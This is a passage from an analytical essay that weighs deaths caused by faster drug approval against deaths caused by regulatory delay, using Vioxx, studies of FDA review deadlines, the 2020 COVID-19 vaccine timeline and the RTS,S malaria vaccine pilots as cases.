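They described the total of about 56,000 life-years as an "extreme upper bound", because it assumes that the drug caused every reported death, that the FDA would never have approved any of the nine drugs without the Act, and that the drugs benefited nobody. Even this total is less than a third of 180,000, the low estimate of the gain. If a life-year is worth $300,000, however, the low estimate falls to 60,000 and the comparison is much closer. The comparison also leaves out some 16,000 reported hospital admissions that did not end in death, and the economists concede that placing a high value on these could reverse the result.

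Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, concluded that the FDA probably put too much weight on safety before 1992. They acknowledged that their estimate of harm left out illness, but thought its other assumptions overstated the harm. They did not mention that many deaths might never have been reported.

### Vioxx

The FDA warns against using its database of reported side effects to work out how often a drug causes harm. Reviews of such reporting systems have found that, for some types of drug, 94 per cent of harmful reactions go unreported. Underreporting is likely to be worst when a drug makes a common illness more common, as encainide, flecainide and Vioxx did. Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999, mainly for arthritis, and withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Many people with arthritis are old enough to have heart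 attacks anyway, so a doctor had little reason to suspect Vioxx.

In a 2005 paper in *The Lancet*, David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues compared heart attacks among members of a large Californian health plan who took Vioxx with those among members who took similar painkillers. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States, 44 per cent of them fatal. That implies 38,720 to 61,600 deaths, roughly 30 to 45 times the number reported to the FDA.

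A recalculation published in 2024 used these deaths instead of the reported ones. The original calculation had counted about 16.2 years of life lost per death. At that rate, Vioxx alone accounted for 627,000 to 998,000 lost life-years, at least twice the highest estimate of the Act's benefit. The recalculation valued this loss at $32 billion to $232 billion. Subtracting the maximum gain of $31 billion leaves a net loss of $1 billion to $201 billion.

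The $1 billion figure makes the Act look better than it should, because it is based on discounting the deaths by 9 per cent a year and the benefits by only 3 per cent. With 3 per cent for both, the smallest net loss is about $18 billion. If the figures for the other eight drugs are unchanged and a life-year is valued at $100,000, about 9,000 Vioxx deaths would cancel out the low estimate of the Act's benefits, and about 17,000 would cancel out the high one. Graham's lowest figure is more than twice that.

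The FDA disputed Graham's estimate. Sandra Kweder, a senior official, said "These are not real deaths" and called them the product of a made-up mathematical model. Nobody can say which heart attacks Vioxx caused, and the national total depends on how well the Californian comparison applies elsewhere. But deaths of this kind can only be counted by statistical estimate, and the figure for lives saved by faster review also comes from a mathematical model, one with less connection to actual patients. Even half of Graham's figure would exceed both break-even points.

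Other parts of the calculation probably exaggerate the harm. The figure of 16.2 years is based on average life expectancy, but many of the people who died must already have had heart disease. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from Vioxx, which was attractive mainly because it was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. It may have prevented some deaths from the kind of ulcer that misoprostol was meant to prevent.

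The most important assumption is that the FDA would have rejected Vioxx without the Act. The agency approved the drug about six months after Merck applied, and it stayed on sale for a little over five years. If the review had taken six months longer and Merck had still withdrawn the drug in 2004, the Act would be responsible for roughly a tenth of the deaths, or 60,000 to 100,000 life-years. Even with the losses from the other withdrawn drugs added, the total is less than the original low estimate of the benefit, so the Act again does more good than harm.

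Merck's critics say the company understood the danger before approval. If reviewers with more time would have discovered it and refused the drug, all the deaths count against the Act. However, the trial that made Merck withdraw Vioxx produced its results five years after approval. A longer review of the original application could not have produced that evidence, but a larger or longer trial before approval might have.

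### Approvals just before the deadline

Vioxx is only one case, so it cannot show whether deadlines generally lead to mistakes. Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, looked for a wider pattern. The FDA has less reason to hurry once a deadline has passed, so approvals ought to bunch up just before it. Carpenter and colleagues found that they did. They compared this to a university limiting the time professors may spend on each essay, which might change the grades as well as the speed of marking.

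Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared the safety of drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline with that of all other new drugs, in a paper published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. A drug counted as a safety problem if it later came off the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious label warning. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives the original figures, and its *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures from July.

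| | Original, March 2008 | Corrected, July 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs approved just before the deadline | 97 | 88 |
| Share with a serious safety problem | 14% | 15% |
| Other drugs | 216 | 226 |
| Share with a serious safety problem | 3% | 5% |
| Odds ratio (calculated from the rows above) | about 5 | about 3 |

The odds of a problem are the number of drugs that had one divided by the number that did not. An odds ratio of 3 means that these odds were three times as high for drugs approved just before the deadline. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* lists Vioxx in that group, along with Baycol, Rezulin and Bextra, a painkiller similar to Vioxx.

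The FDA said that its approval dates differed from Carpenter's and that it could not reproduce his results. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, said the great majority of approvals came at or just before the deadline. That is hard to reconcile with the study, which put less than a third of the drugs in that group. Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug centre, insisted the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready, and a spokesman said managers had permission to miss deadlines. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA had missed some too. The result was weaker after the corrections but did not disappear.

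The pattern may not be due to haste, because reviewers probably approve straightforward drugs early, which leaves the difficult ones for the last weeks. But drugs approved after the deadline should be difficult too, and Carpenter and colleagues found that their safety history also differed from that of drugs approved just before it. That is some evidence against this explanation, although the original comparison included only 21 drugs with serious problems. Carpenter said that nobody could point to a particular drug and show that two more months would have made a difference. He favoured relying less on deadlines and hiring many more staff, which could keep most of the gain in speed.

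In *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, Grabowski and Wang reached the more reassuring conclusion that drugs with shorter reviews did not have more reports of serious side effects. They examined 293 drugs approved between 1992 and 2002, counting reports in the year each drug went on sale and the two years after, and adjusted for sales, the kind of patient, the type of drug and how novel it was. In one version of the analysis, cutting a review by a year was associated with 1.2 more reported deaths a year for each drug, but this association disappeared when they used a method less sensitive to a few extreme cases.

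They did find that drugs were safer for Americans when other countries used them first. A drug that reached the United States a year after its first launch abroad had about 20 fewer reports of serious side effects a year than one launched first in the United States, compared with an average of 60. This fits the thalidomide story, and it means that ending the drug lag had a drawback, because American patients now discover more of the side effects themselves.

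The study relies on the same voluntary reports that contained only 2 to 3 per cent of the Vioxx deaths that Graham estimated. Under-reporting matters less for comparing drugs than for counting deaths, provided it is similar for every drug. It would be worse for a drug that causes ordinary heart attacks, so the study could easily miss another drug like Vioxx.

Other research is divided. Grabowski and Wang note that the economist Mary Olson found faster reviews between 1990 and 1995 were associated with more serious side effects. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of black box warnings before and after the Act. Their co-author Clark Nardinelli was the FDA economist who answered Carpenter in the medical journal. Philipson and colleagues found that about 2 to 3 per cent of drugs were withdrawn both before and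 after 1992, but acknowledged that they would probably have missed a real change because withdrawals were so few. A change in the number of withdrawals would also be a poor guide to deaths, since one widely used drug can do more harm than all the other withdrawn drugs combined.

### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

Drug companies' fees now pay for about 70 per cent of the FDA's work on human drugs, according to *Blocking Breakthroughs* (Marchand and Williams, 2026), a report for the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns for less restrictive drug approval. Critics on both left and right suspect that this makes the agency too friendly to the industry. Marchand and Williams reply that rejections have become more common as the fees have grown. They found that rejections rose sharply from 2024 to 2025, to nearly the highest share of decisions in a decade, excluding 2016, when there were unusually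 few applications. Their count is rough because they pieced it together from news reports and company accounts, and it doesn't show whether the rejected drugs were any good.

One of their examples is Ebvallo, a treatment for a rare blood cancer that can follow a transplant. The European Union approved it in December 2022, and Britain and Switzerland followed. The FDA rejected it in January 2025 because of problems at a factory. A year later the FDA accepted that the factory problems were fixed but rejected the treatment again because it no longer considered the main trial adequate. The company called this a complete reversal. If Ebvallo works as well as European regulators believe, the delay is probably costing lives, but not many, because only about 150 Americans a year develop the disease and some respond to existing treatment.

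In another example, the FDA has three times rejected a version of the drug bevacizumab made for an eye disease that blinds older people. Most patients lose much less by waiting for this version, because doctors already inject the cancer version, repackaged into small syringes at some risk of contamination. A count of rejected or delayed drugs is therefore a poor measure of the harm to patients.

Attempts to speed up reviews have also run into trouble. Marty Makary, a recent FDA commissioner, set up a voucher programme for especially quick reviews of drugs he considered national priorities. Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that by November 2026 the agency had quietly shelved the programme and had apparently also stopped publishing its rejection letters. Without the letters, outsiders will find it harder to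 tell a sensible rejection from a wrongful delay.

The FDA also had more than 1,000 vacancies that month, after many of its staff left in 2025 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). By 1 December, some analysts expected the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). The 1992 bargain was meant to speed up reviews by paying for more reviewers, so a staff shortage could mean slower reviews, more hurried ones, or both.

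In the newest study of speed and safety, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions Before and After* (December 2025), Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues measured how soon after approval the FDA took its first safety action on a drug. According to a summary in the medical journal AJMC, drugs in the "breakthrough" programme, which gives promising treatments extra help from the FDA, had their first action in about a tenth of the time it took for other drugs. The first action also came early, in about a sixth of the time, for drugs whose review had lasted more than 400 days, probably because reviewers spend longer on drugs that already look troublesome.

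An early safety action does not necessarily mean that the FDA approved a drug too soon. *Speed vs safety in the FDA's new drug approvals* (Doshi, 2017) discussed a similar finding, that drugs approved through faster routes had more safety changes to their labels. Reviewers might have missed dangers because they were rushing, or the FDA might have been watching these drugs closely and warning doctors promptly. The 2025 study gives some support to the second explanation, because drugs that the FDA had ordered companies to keep studying had their first safety action in about a third of the usual time. The first safety action for rare-disease drugs took more than eight times as long, probably because so few people take them that harm is slow to appear.

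## COVID-19 vaccines in 2020

Peltzman could not say which diseases his missing drugs would have treated. The COVID-19 vaccines are an easier case because we know what they prevent and have daily records of deaths and doses. Moderna finished designing its vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The FDA authorised it on 18 December. More than 300,000 Americans died of the disease between those dates. The FDA controlled only part of those eleven months. *This was the fastest vaccine rollout ever*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, nevertheless treats all of them as time spent getting through the FDA's testing process, and places the people whom a faster rollout would have saved in an invisible graveyard.

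### Where the eleven months went

| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design, first batch and preparation for human trials | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials of safety and dose | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Phase 3 trial, up to the application | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

Trials took three-quarters of the time and the review about a twentieth. The company had its first batch for human trials ready by 7 February, according to the fact-checking site Gigafact. The whole process was very fast by normal standards. In March 2020 the drug industry's trade association had said a vaccine would take 12 to 18 months at best.

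Some of the trial time may have been avoidable. Moderna had encouraging results from its first volunteers by late spring (Rosenheck 2022, *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*). But its phase 3 trial did not begin until 27 July, the same day that Pfizer and the German company BioNTech began theirs for a similar vaccine.

Companies usually put off large-scale manufacturing because they do not want to make millions of doses of a vaccine that may fail. The US government took on much of that risk through Operation Warp Speed, which spent more than $18 billion on trials and on production that began before the results were known. Pfizer accepted only a promise to buy its doses. Because production started early, manufacturing added little to the eleven months, but it limited how many people could benefit at the end of them.

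The FDA's most disputed decision came on 6 October, when it asked companies to follow trial participants for a median of two months after the last injection before applying for an emergency use authorisation. Such an authorisation lets people use an unapproved product during a declared emergency if its known and potential benefits outweigh the risks. The agency also wanted to see at least five severe cases among people on placebo, according to GBH's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020). The guidance, which the White House had held up for weeks, made a vaccine before the November presidential election very unlikely.

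Krause and Gruber (2020), two of the FDA's senior vaccine officials, explained the choice of two months in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Harm plausibly caused by a vaccine generally starts within six weeks of the injection. The body's early antibodies peak within about a month, so brief protection might look more lasting than it is in a shorter trial. The FDA normally wants at least six months of safety data before it approves a vaccine. The World Health Organization was proposing three months for its own emergency list. RAPS reports that the consumer representative on the FDA's advisory committee asked, "Isn't two months a little short?"

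Both Pfizer's chief executive and the FDA presented the request for two months of follow-up as central to the timing, according to BioCentury's *Bourla, FDA leaders say two-month follow-up key to timing* (2020). Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked, and it applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had the safety data. The request therefore delayed the application by about eleven days if Pfizer could otherwise have applied as soon as it had its result. Under a one-month rule, the safety data would have been ready in late October, and Pfizer might then have analysed its results earlier too, so the delay could have been as much as a month.

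### Two prices for a six-month delay

Mulligan, whose paper also covered generic drugs, estimated the cost of a six-month vaccine delay in two ways. The first multiplies the deaths a vaccine would have prevented by the value of a statistical life, the sum economists assign to preventing one expected death. The usual American figure is about $10 million, but Mulligan reduced it to $2.1 million because most of the people who died were old or ill. He used an estimate that they would otherwise have had the equivalent of about four more healthy years, compared with 19 for the general population.

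At 500,000 deaths a year, 250,000 Americans die in six months. A vaccine that prevents 90 per cent of those deaths saves 225,000 people. At $2.1 million per life, adjusted for age and illness, that is worth about $0.47 trillion. Without the adjustment, it would be worth about $2.2 trillion.

Like Gieringer's rule, this calculation assumes that the delay pushed back every stage of the rollout equally, not that the whole country would have been vaccinated on the day of authorisation. That assumption holds only if the factories could also have been ready six months sooner. The calculation also assumes that nearly everyone eventually takes the vaccine, but many Americans did not.

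Mulligan's second method adds what people gave up to avoid infection, such as work, schooling and ordinary social life. In an earlier paper, *Economic Activity and the Value of Medical Innovation during a Pandemic*, Mulligan (2021) estimated that a full shutdown would cost almost $18,000 per household per quarter, or $4.3 trillion for the country over six months. Such a shutdown would cut private production by 25.4 per cent. If a vaccine's arrival raised production by 3 per cent, he counted 3/25.4 of the $4.3 trillion, or $0.51 trillion, as a cost of delay.

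| Six-month delay, second method | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed rise in production when the vaccine arrives | 3% | 10% |
| Assumed fall in deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Cost of avoiding infection | $0.51 trillion | $1.70 trillion |
| Cost of deaths | $0.17 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| Total | $0.68 trillion | $2.05 trillion |

(Deaths fall by less than 90 per cent here because people with a vaccine go out more, which exposes them to the virus again.)

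The assumed rise in production accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the gap between the lowest and highest totals. Mulligan chose 3, 5 and 10 per cent as plausible values for this rise and did not measure it. More than half of every total is the cost of avoiding infection, so "a trillion dollars" is not a measure of lives lost.

In theory the two methods should give the same answer, provided people stop taking precautions when another would do more harm than good. But even the lowest total from the second method is above $0.47 trillion. Mulligan concludes that either some of his numbers are wrong or Americans took too many precautions, and he thinks closing schools was one of them. If so, school boards are responsible for part of the loss. He replies that the FDA has to work with conditions as they are, and many districts did refuse to reopen until teachers had been vaccinated. He also makes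 the good point that no regulator tests school closures for safety and efficacy, though people turn to such measures when they cannot get a vaccine.

Neither method shows that the FDA delayed the vaccines by six months. Mulligan picked that period as an illustration and invites readers to scale it up or down. Six months before the first authorisation was mid-June 2020, when the phase 3 trials had not started, so avoiding a delay that long would have meant vaccinating the public without their results.

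### Pfizer's three weeks

The 21 days between Pfizer's application on 20 November and the FDA's authorisation of the vaccine on 11 December are a better test of the agency's own speed. At Mulligan's death rate, a vaccine that prevented 90 per cent of deaths would have saved about 26,000 Americans in that time.

However, the country had only 6.4 million doses when the FDA authorised the vaccine, according to RAPS. The government sent 2.9 million to the states, held back another 2.9 million for the same people's second injections and kept 500,000 in reserve. The first shipment could therefore start to protect 2.9 million people, fewer than one American in a hundred. If those people had been chosen at random from the population, protecting them three weeks earlier would have saved about 230 lives.

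The government intended the first doses for health workers and residents of nursing homes and similar places. Those residents were about 1 per cent of the population but accounted for roughly a third of COVID-19 deaths. If they had received all 2.9 million doses, avoiding the three-week delay would have saved about 8,600 lives. But they shared the doses with health workers, most of whom were at much lower risk of dying.

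These sums include only the doses already in hand, and an earlier start might also have brought later vaccinations forward. Wang, Du and colleagues modelled that effect for Austin, Texas, in *Effects of COVID-19 Vaccination Timing and Risk Prioritization on Mortality Rates* (2021). In their model, if half the population accepted a vaccine that blocked infection, a rollout starting in mid-January 2021 prevented 52 per cent of later deaths, compared with 34 per cent for one starting a month later.

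For the whole country, Yamana, Galanti and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of COVID-19 vaccination in the US*, estimated that vaccines prevented 123,000 deaths by early June 2021, while about 247,000 people died. If the country had behaved like Austin, a month's delay would have cost 18 per cent of the combined 370,000, and three weeks about 45,000 lives. This is a crude extrapolation from uncertain numbers. The interval around the 123,000 runs from 403,000 deaths prevented to 74,000 extra deaths, because nobody knows how fast the virus would have spread without vaccines. (Some of the researchers worked for Pfizer.)

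The estimate of 45,000 also assumes that every later dose would have arrived three weeks sooner. In the national model, most of the cases that vaccines prevented would have occurred between April and June 2021, when millions of people a week were getting doses that manufacturers had not yet made in November 2020. The FDA could not have made those doses arrive sooner by authorizing the vaccines earlier.

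In the first weeks, though, manufacturers produced doses faster than Americans received them. Pfizer (2020) complained on 17 December that it had millions of doses in its warehouse and no instructions about where to send them. Moderna told the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021) that it had delivered 17.8 million doses to the government by the end of December, while Americans received only about 15 million doses from all makers in the first month. An earlier start would have given the states more time to sort out these problems. The three-week delay probably caused thousands of deaths, and perhaps the low tens of thousands.

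Some of the delay was unavoidable, because regulators had to check the data. In its review of Moderna's vaccine, the FDA (2020) had separate specialists look at the product, the factories, the labelling and the integrity of the trial data. Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December and began using it on 8 December, according to Health Desk's *What do we know about the Pfizer vaccine so far?*. The FDA authorised the same vaccine nine days after Britain did.

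Officials could also have protected more people with the same supply by giving everyone one dose first. Wang and colleagues estimated that a single dose with 82 per cent efficacy would prevent 66 per cent of deaths in Austin if it blocked infection. This was more than the usual two doses would prevent, because twice as many people could be vaccinated. The advantage mostly disappeared if one dose was only 52 per cent effective. Britain adopted this approach, but the United States refused because no trial had tested that schedule.

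Supply mattered even more in poorer countries. Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, modelled the effect of starting vaccination 232 days earlier, on 20 April 2020. They estimated that this would have prevented 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, only 1.3 million of them in rich countries. More manufacturing and stronger health systems would have raised the total to 11 million. But Moderna was only five weeks into its first human trial on 20 April, so these figures estimate the benefit of much faster science and production. Regulators could not have prevented those deaths by reviewing applications faster.

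### Infecting volunteers on purpose

Phase 3 trials are slow partly because researchers have to wait for people to catch the disease. In March 2020, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith) proposed skipping that wait with a human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Researchers would first find a dose of virus that infected most unvaccinated people without making them sicker than natural infection would. Then they would give about 100 healthy people aged 20 to 45 either a vaccine or a placebo, expose them all to the virus in isolation and compare the results. If the vaccine worked, at least 3,000 more people, including elderly people, would take it in an ordinary study to look for side effects.

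The danger to volunteers, the obvious objection, was fairly small. Early Chinese data suggested that 0.03 per cent of infected young people died, which means a 3 per cent chance of at least one death among 100 volunteers. By the time British researchers submitted their plan, they put a healthy young volunteer's risk of death at 1 in 250,000. The risk of long COVID was harder to assess. Eyal and colleagues argued that society already lets people volunteer for work with comparable risks, such as firefighting, and that many of the volunteers would have caught the virus anyway.

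Time was a bigger problem. Researchers needed to manufacture a strain of the virus, find secure wards and run the dosing study before they could test any vaccine. Rosenheck reports estimates that this preparation would take anywhere from a few months to more than a year. British researchers infected their first volunteers in March 2021, three months after Britain began vaccinating the public.

If a challenge trial had been ready to start by the end of July 2020, when the phase 3 trials began, it would have shown whether the vaccine worked by late September or early October, at least a month before Pfizer's trial did. That allows for two injections, a pause for immunity to develop and two weeks of observation. But a study of side effects would still have been necessary. Eyal and colleagues planned to run it after the challenge trial and expected it to take several months, so it would have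 finished later than the real trials. To finish sooner, researchers would have had to start the safety study in the spring or early summer, before they knew whether the vaccine worked, and they could have started ordinary phase 3 trials early in the same way.

Challenge trials also could not show how well a vaccine protected the old and sick, who accounted for most deaths. They were most useful as insurance. If lockdowns had nearly eliminated the virus, phase 3 trials might have taken years to record enough cases, and if the first vaccines had failed, a challenge trial could have identified the best of the remaining candidates. If a vaccine made the disease worse, a challenge trial could also have revealed this after only a few people had taken it. These are good reasons to prepare such trials before the next pandemic, but in 2020 the virus was spreading so widely that ordinary phase 3 trials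 worked quickly.

### Hydroxychloroquine, and what the full trials bought

The FDA had already made the opposite mistake that year by authorising a drug too soon. On 28 March it gave emergency authorisation to hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug that President Trump had promoted, for some hospital patients with COVID-19. The evidence was little more than laboratory experiments and small studies without proper comparison groups. British researchers then tested it in a randomised trial called RECOVERY. Within 28 days, 27 per cent of the 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine had died, compared with 25 per cent of the 3,155 on usual care. The difference could be chance, but the drug plainly wasn't saving lives. The FDA revoked its authorisation on 15 June, citing this result and the risk of heart problems.

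The British trial had a result only about ten weeks after enrolling its first patients, so good evidence could be gathered quickly. A similar mistake with a vaccine would have been much worse, because governments were about to give it to hundreds of millions of healthy people.

In the summer of 2020 nobody knew that the leading vaccines would work as well as they did. Moderna's prevented 94 per cent of cases in its phase 3 trial, and Pfizer's did about as well. A vaccine from the German company CureVac, which used the same general technology, was only 48 per cent effective in a large trial the following year. A government that skipped phase 3 might have given people a much less effective vaccine that winter. The trials also ruled out common serious side effects, at least in the first two months, though even 44,000 participants are too few to detect very rare ones.

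The FDA's other reason for caution was public confidence. Pew Research Center polls cited by the economist Richard McKenzie found that 72 per cent of Americans were willing to be vaccinated in May 2020 and only 51 per cent in September, as politicians argued over the approval process. Krause and Gruber warned that shortening the follow-up could destroy the scientific credibility of any authorisation. Nobody knows how many people took the vaccine because the FDA insisted on two months of follow-up.

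The Austin model suggests that public acceptance of the vaccine mattered less than speed at first. Raising the share of people who accepted it from 50 to 90 per cent raised the share of deaths prevented only from 52 to 56 per cent, while a month's delay lowered that share by 18 percentage points. While doses were scarce, a person who refused one left it for somebody else. Refusals did much more harm from the summer of 2021, when the United States had more vaccine than people willing to take it.

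## The malaria vaccine RTS,S and its pilot programme

In July 2015 the European Medicines Agency, which also reviews some medicines meant only for use outside Europe, concluded that the benefits of the malaria vaccine RTS,S outweighed its risks. But the World Health Organization (WHO), whose advice many African governments and international funders follow, asked for pilot programmes before it would recommend wide use. The pilots began in April 2019, and WHO recommended the vaccine for wide use in October 2021. Malaria was killing about half a million people a year during this period, most of them young African children.

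### What worried WHO

The main trial ran from 2009 to 2014 at 11 sites in seven African countries. Researchers randomly assigned 8,922 children aged 5 to 17 months and 6,537 younger infants to four doses of RTS,S, three doses, or unrelated vaccines as a control. Older children who received four doses had 39 per cent fewer malaria attacks over four years and about 32 per cent fewer severe ones, according to WHO's *Full evidence report on the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine* (2021). Protection was 68 per cent in the six months after the third dose but had almost vanished by the end of the trial. The vaccine worked less well in the infants, so WHO considered it only for the older group.

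Three other results were worrying. Guerra Mendoza, Garric and colleagues (2019), in *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children*, give the numbers. (Several of them worked for GSK, which makes the vaccine.)

| | RTS,S, three or four doses | Control vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis, older group | 21 of 5,948 | 1 of 2,974 |
| Cerebral malaria, older group | 43 of 5,948 | 10 of 2,974 |
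| Deaths among girls, both age groups | 123 of 5,091 (2.4%) | 33 of 2,603 (1.3%) |
| Deaths among boys, both age groups | 95 of 5,215 (1.8%) | 55 of 2,550 (2.2%) |

If the vaccine had no effect on meningitis, the control group would have had at most one of the 22 cases in only about one trial in 600. But the researchers were monitoring many conditions in two age groups, and in a hundred independent comparisons, at least one result this lopsided would occur about 15 per cent of the time. Other details also pointed to chance. Nearly two-thirds of the cases came from two of the 11 sites, the cases had several different causes, and some appeared more than 1,000 days after the first dose. Among the infants, meningitis was equally common with and without RTS,S. Two outside experts confirmed only 12 of the 22 cases, although all 12 were in vaccinated children.

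The evidence on cerebral malaria, in which the disease causes a coma, was weaker. A computer program had picked out the cases from hospital data after the trial. It found 7 cases in one vaccinated group and 15 in the other before the fourth dose, when both groups had received the same injections. The experts reviewed the records and found 37 possible cases, 28 in vaccinated children and 9 in the controls. The control group would have 9 or fewer of these cases by chance about one time in six.

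The deaths among girls were the hardest finding to dismiss. A difference that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand trials. However, the researchers had not planned to compare the sexes, and the death rate among girls in the control group was unusually low. Klein, Shann and colleagues (2016) stressed in *RTS,S Malaria Vaccine and Increased Mortality in Girls* that the vaccine had not reduced deaths overall. One of them, Peter Aaby, had already reported higher death rates in girls after other vaccines that contain no live organisms, so this result surprised him less.

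European regulators and WHO's advisers thought all three signals might be due to chance. That was reasonable, but the potential harm was large if they were wrong. Counting both sexes, 2.1 per cent of vaccinated children had died, compared with 1.7 per cent of the controls. If that gap was real, the vaccine would cause about 400 extra deaths for every 100,000 children vaccinated, whereas models at the time predicted it would prevent 200 to 700. The trial could not establish whether the vaccine would reduce deaths overall, partly because its participants received such good medical care that few died of malaria.

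WHO also doubted that families would return for the fourth dose, due around a child's second birthday. In the Kenyan areas that later joined the pilots, 85 per cent of children had received a first measles injection but only 48 per cent a second. In the trial, children who had only three doses had fewer cases of severe malaria than the controls at first but more later, so three doses seemed to give no overall protection against severe malaria. Protected children catch malaria less often and so build up less natural immunity.

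This worry had faded before the pilots produced any results. A new analysis of the trial found that the three-dose group already had more severe malaria than the four-dose group before the fourth dose was due, so the trial had probably exaggerated the importance of the fourth dose. Researchers also followed some of the children for up to seven years and found no overall excess of severe malaria after three doses. In models, the first three doses accounted for more than 90 per cent of the benefit. WHO's advisers agreed in 2019 that a recommendation need not depend on how many children returned for the fourth dose.

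### What the pilots found

Ghana, Kenya and Malawi divided their pilot regions into 158 areas, each with about 4,000 births a year, and randomly chose half of them to start vaccinating in 2019. GSK donated up to 10 million doses. Staff at 18 hospitals looked for meningitis and severe malaria, and a network of local people reported children's deaths. To allow for differences between areas, researchers calculated the ratio of deaths among children young enough to have been offered the vaccine to deaths among other young children nearby. They then compared this ratio between the areas with and without the vaccine.

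The evaluation was due to last four years, but WHO planned to decide as soon as the safety questions were settled and the data on severe malaria or deaths pointed to a benefit. Both conditions were met after two years. By April 2021, 652,673 children had received at least one dose, according to *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024).

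The pilots showed no sign of the three dangers. Meningitis occurred in the vaccine areas at 0.63 times the rate elsewhere (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 1.79). About three-quarters of the children there had been vaccinated, so a tenfold risk would have multiplied the cases several times over. The ratio for cerebral malaria was 1.03, but its interval ran from 0.61 to 1.74, so a modest increase remained possible. Deaths were 5 per cent lower among girls and 9 per cent lower among boys, and the difference between the sexes could easily be chance. Hospital admissions for severe malaria fell by 32 per cent among children old enough to have had three doses, and deaths from all causes except injury by 9 per cent.

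The final results, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, gave an estimated 13 per cent fall in deaths, with an interval of 3 to 23 per cent. This is an average for all eligible children in the vaccine areas, including those who were never vaccinated. CIDRAP's *RTS,S malaria vaccine averted 1 in 8 deaths among eligible kids* reports that in 2022 about 71 per cent of children there had received three doses and 40 per cent the fourth. *Major study confirms impact of the malaria vaccine* (Joi, 2026) points out that the benefit came without high coverage. Joi wrote it for Gavi, an international fund that pays for vaccines in poor countries and helped to pay for the pilots.

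### Where the six years went

WHO needed the pilots for evidence on safety, but they ran for only about a third of the wait. Works in Progress' *Why we didn't get a malaria vaccine sooner* (2023) blames much of the rest on the need to raise money and hire staff. WHO had chosen the three countries by April 2016. Its ethics committee approved the plan in February 2018, and the first injections followed 14 months later. Some of this preparation was necessary, since hospitals had to be able to tell meningitis from cerebral malaria, but it is hard to see why it needed three years. GSK put its manufacturing of the vaccine on hold in the meantime.

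The number of lives lost to the delay depends mainly on how much vaccine would have been available. National Geographic's *Why the WHO endorsed the first malaria vaccine* gives an estimate that RTS,S could save 11,000 to 35,000 young children a year in parts of 21 African countries. Multiplying that estimate by the length of the delay assumes those places would have had enough vaccine, money and clinics from the start of it.

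In reality, supply was short. Works in Progress reported in 2023 that countries had been allocated 18 million doses for the next few years. If "the next few years" means three, that is 6 million doses a year, enough for 1.5 million children at four doses each. WHO's two models predicted 417 and 448 fewer deaths for every 100,000 children vaccinated. At about 430 per 100,000, a year's supply would save roughly 6,500 lives. The table assumes that GSK could have produced that many doses a year from 2015 and that families would have used all of them.

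| Stage | Months | Deaths, limited supply | Deaths, ample supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to ask for pilots, July 2015 to January 2016 | 6 | 3,000 | 6,000–18,000 |
| Preparing the pilots, to April 2019 | 39 | 21,000 | 36,000–114,000 |
| Collecting two years of data, to April 2021 | 24 | 13,000 | 22,000–70,000 |
| Analysis and recommendation, to October 2021 | 5 | 3,000 | 5,000–15,000 |
| Total (rounded separately) | 74 | 40,000 | 68,000–216,000 |

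Even 40,000 may be too high, because the pilots prevented fewer deaths per child than the models predicted. A 13 per cent reduction works out at about 830 of the deaths that researchers would otherwise have recorded, among 1.1 million children who had three doses, or fewer than 80 per 100,000. The eventual figure must be higher, since the local reporters missed some deaths and many of the children had been vaccinated only recently. At the observed rate, however, the whole wait cost about 7,000 lives. A plausible range is therefore 7,000 to 40,000, of which 3,000 to 16,000 fall in the 29 months between the first pilot injections and the recommendation. (The children vaccinated in the pilots reduce these figures slightly.)

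The true number could be above this range if a firm order in 2015 would have led GSK to expand production faster. It could also be below the range, because funding and delivering a vaccine takes time after it is recommended. Gavi approved money for a wider roll-out only in December 2021, according to Knowable Magazine, and Ghana was extending the vaccine to its comparison areas in March 2023, according to *POST introduction evaluation (PIE) of the malaria vaccine*. Funders might have hesitated in 2015 too, since some experts doubted that such short-lived protection justified routine use. *The Future of the RTS,S/AS01 Malaria Vaccine* (Gosling and von Seidlein, 2016) suggested saving the vaccine for campaigns to eliminate malaria where the disease was already uncommon.

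### Were the pilots worth it?

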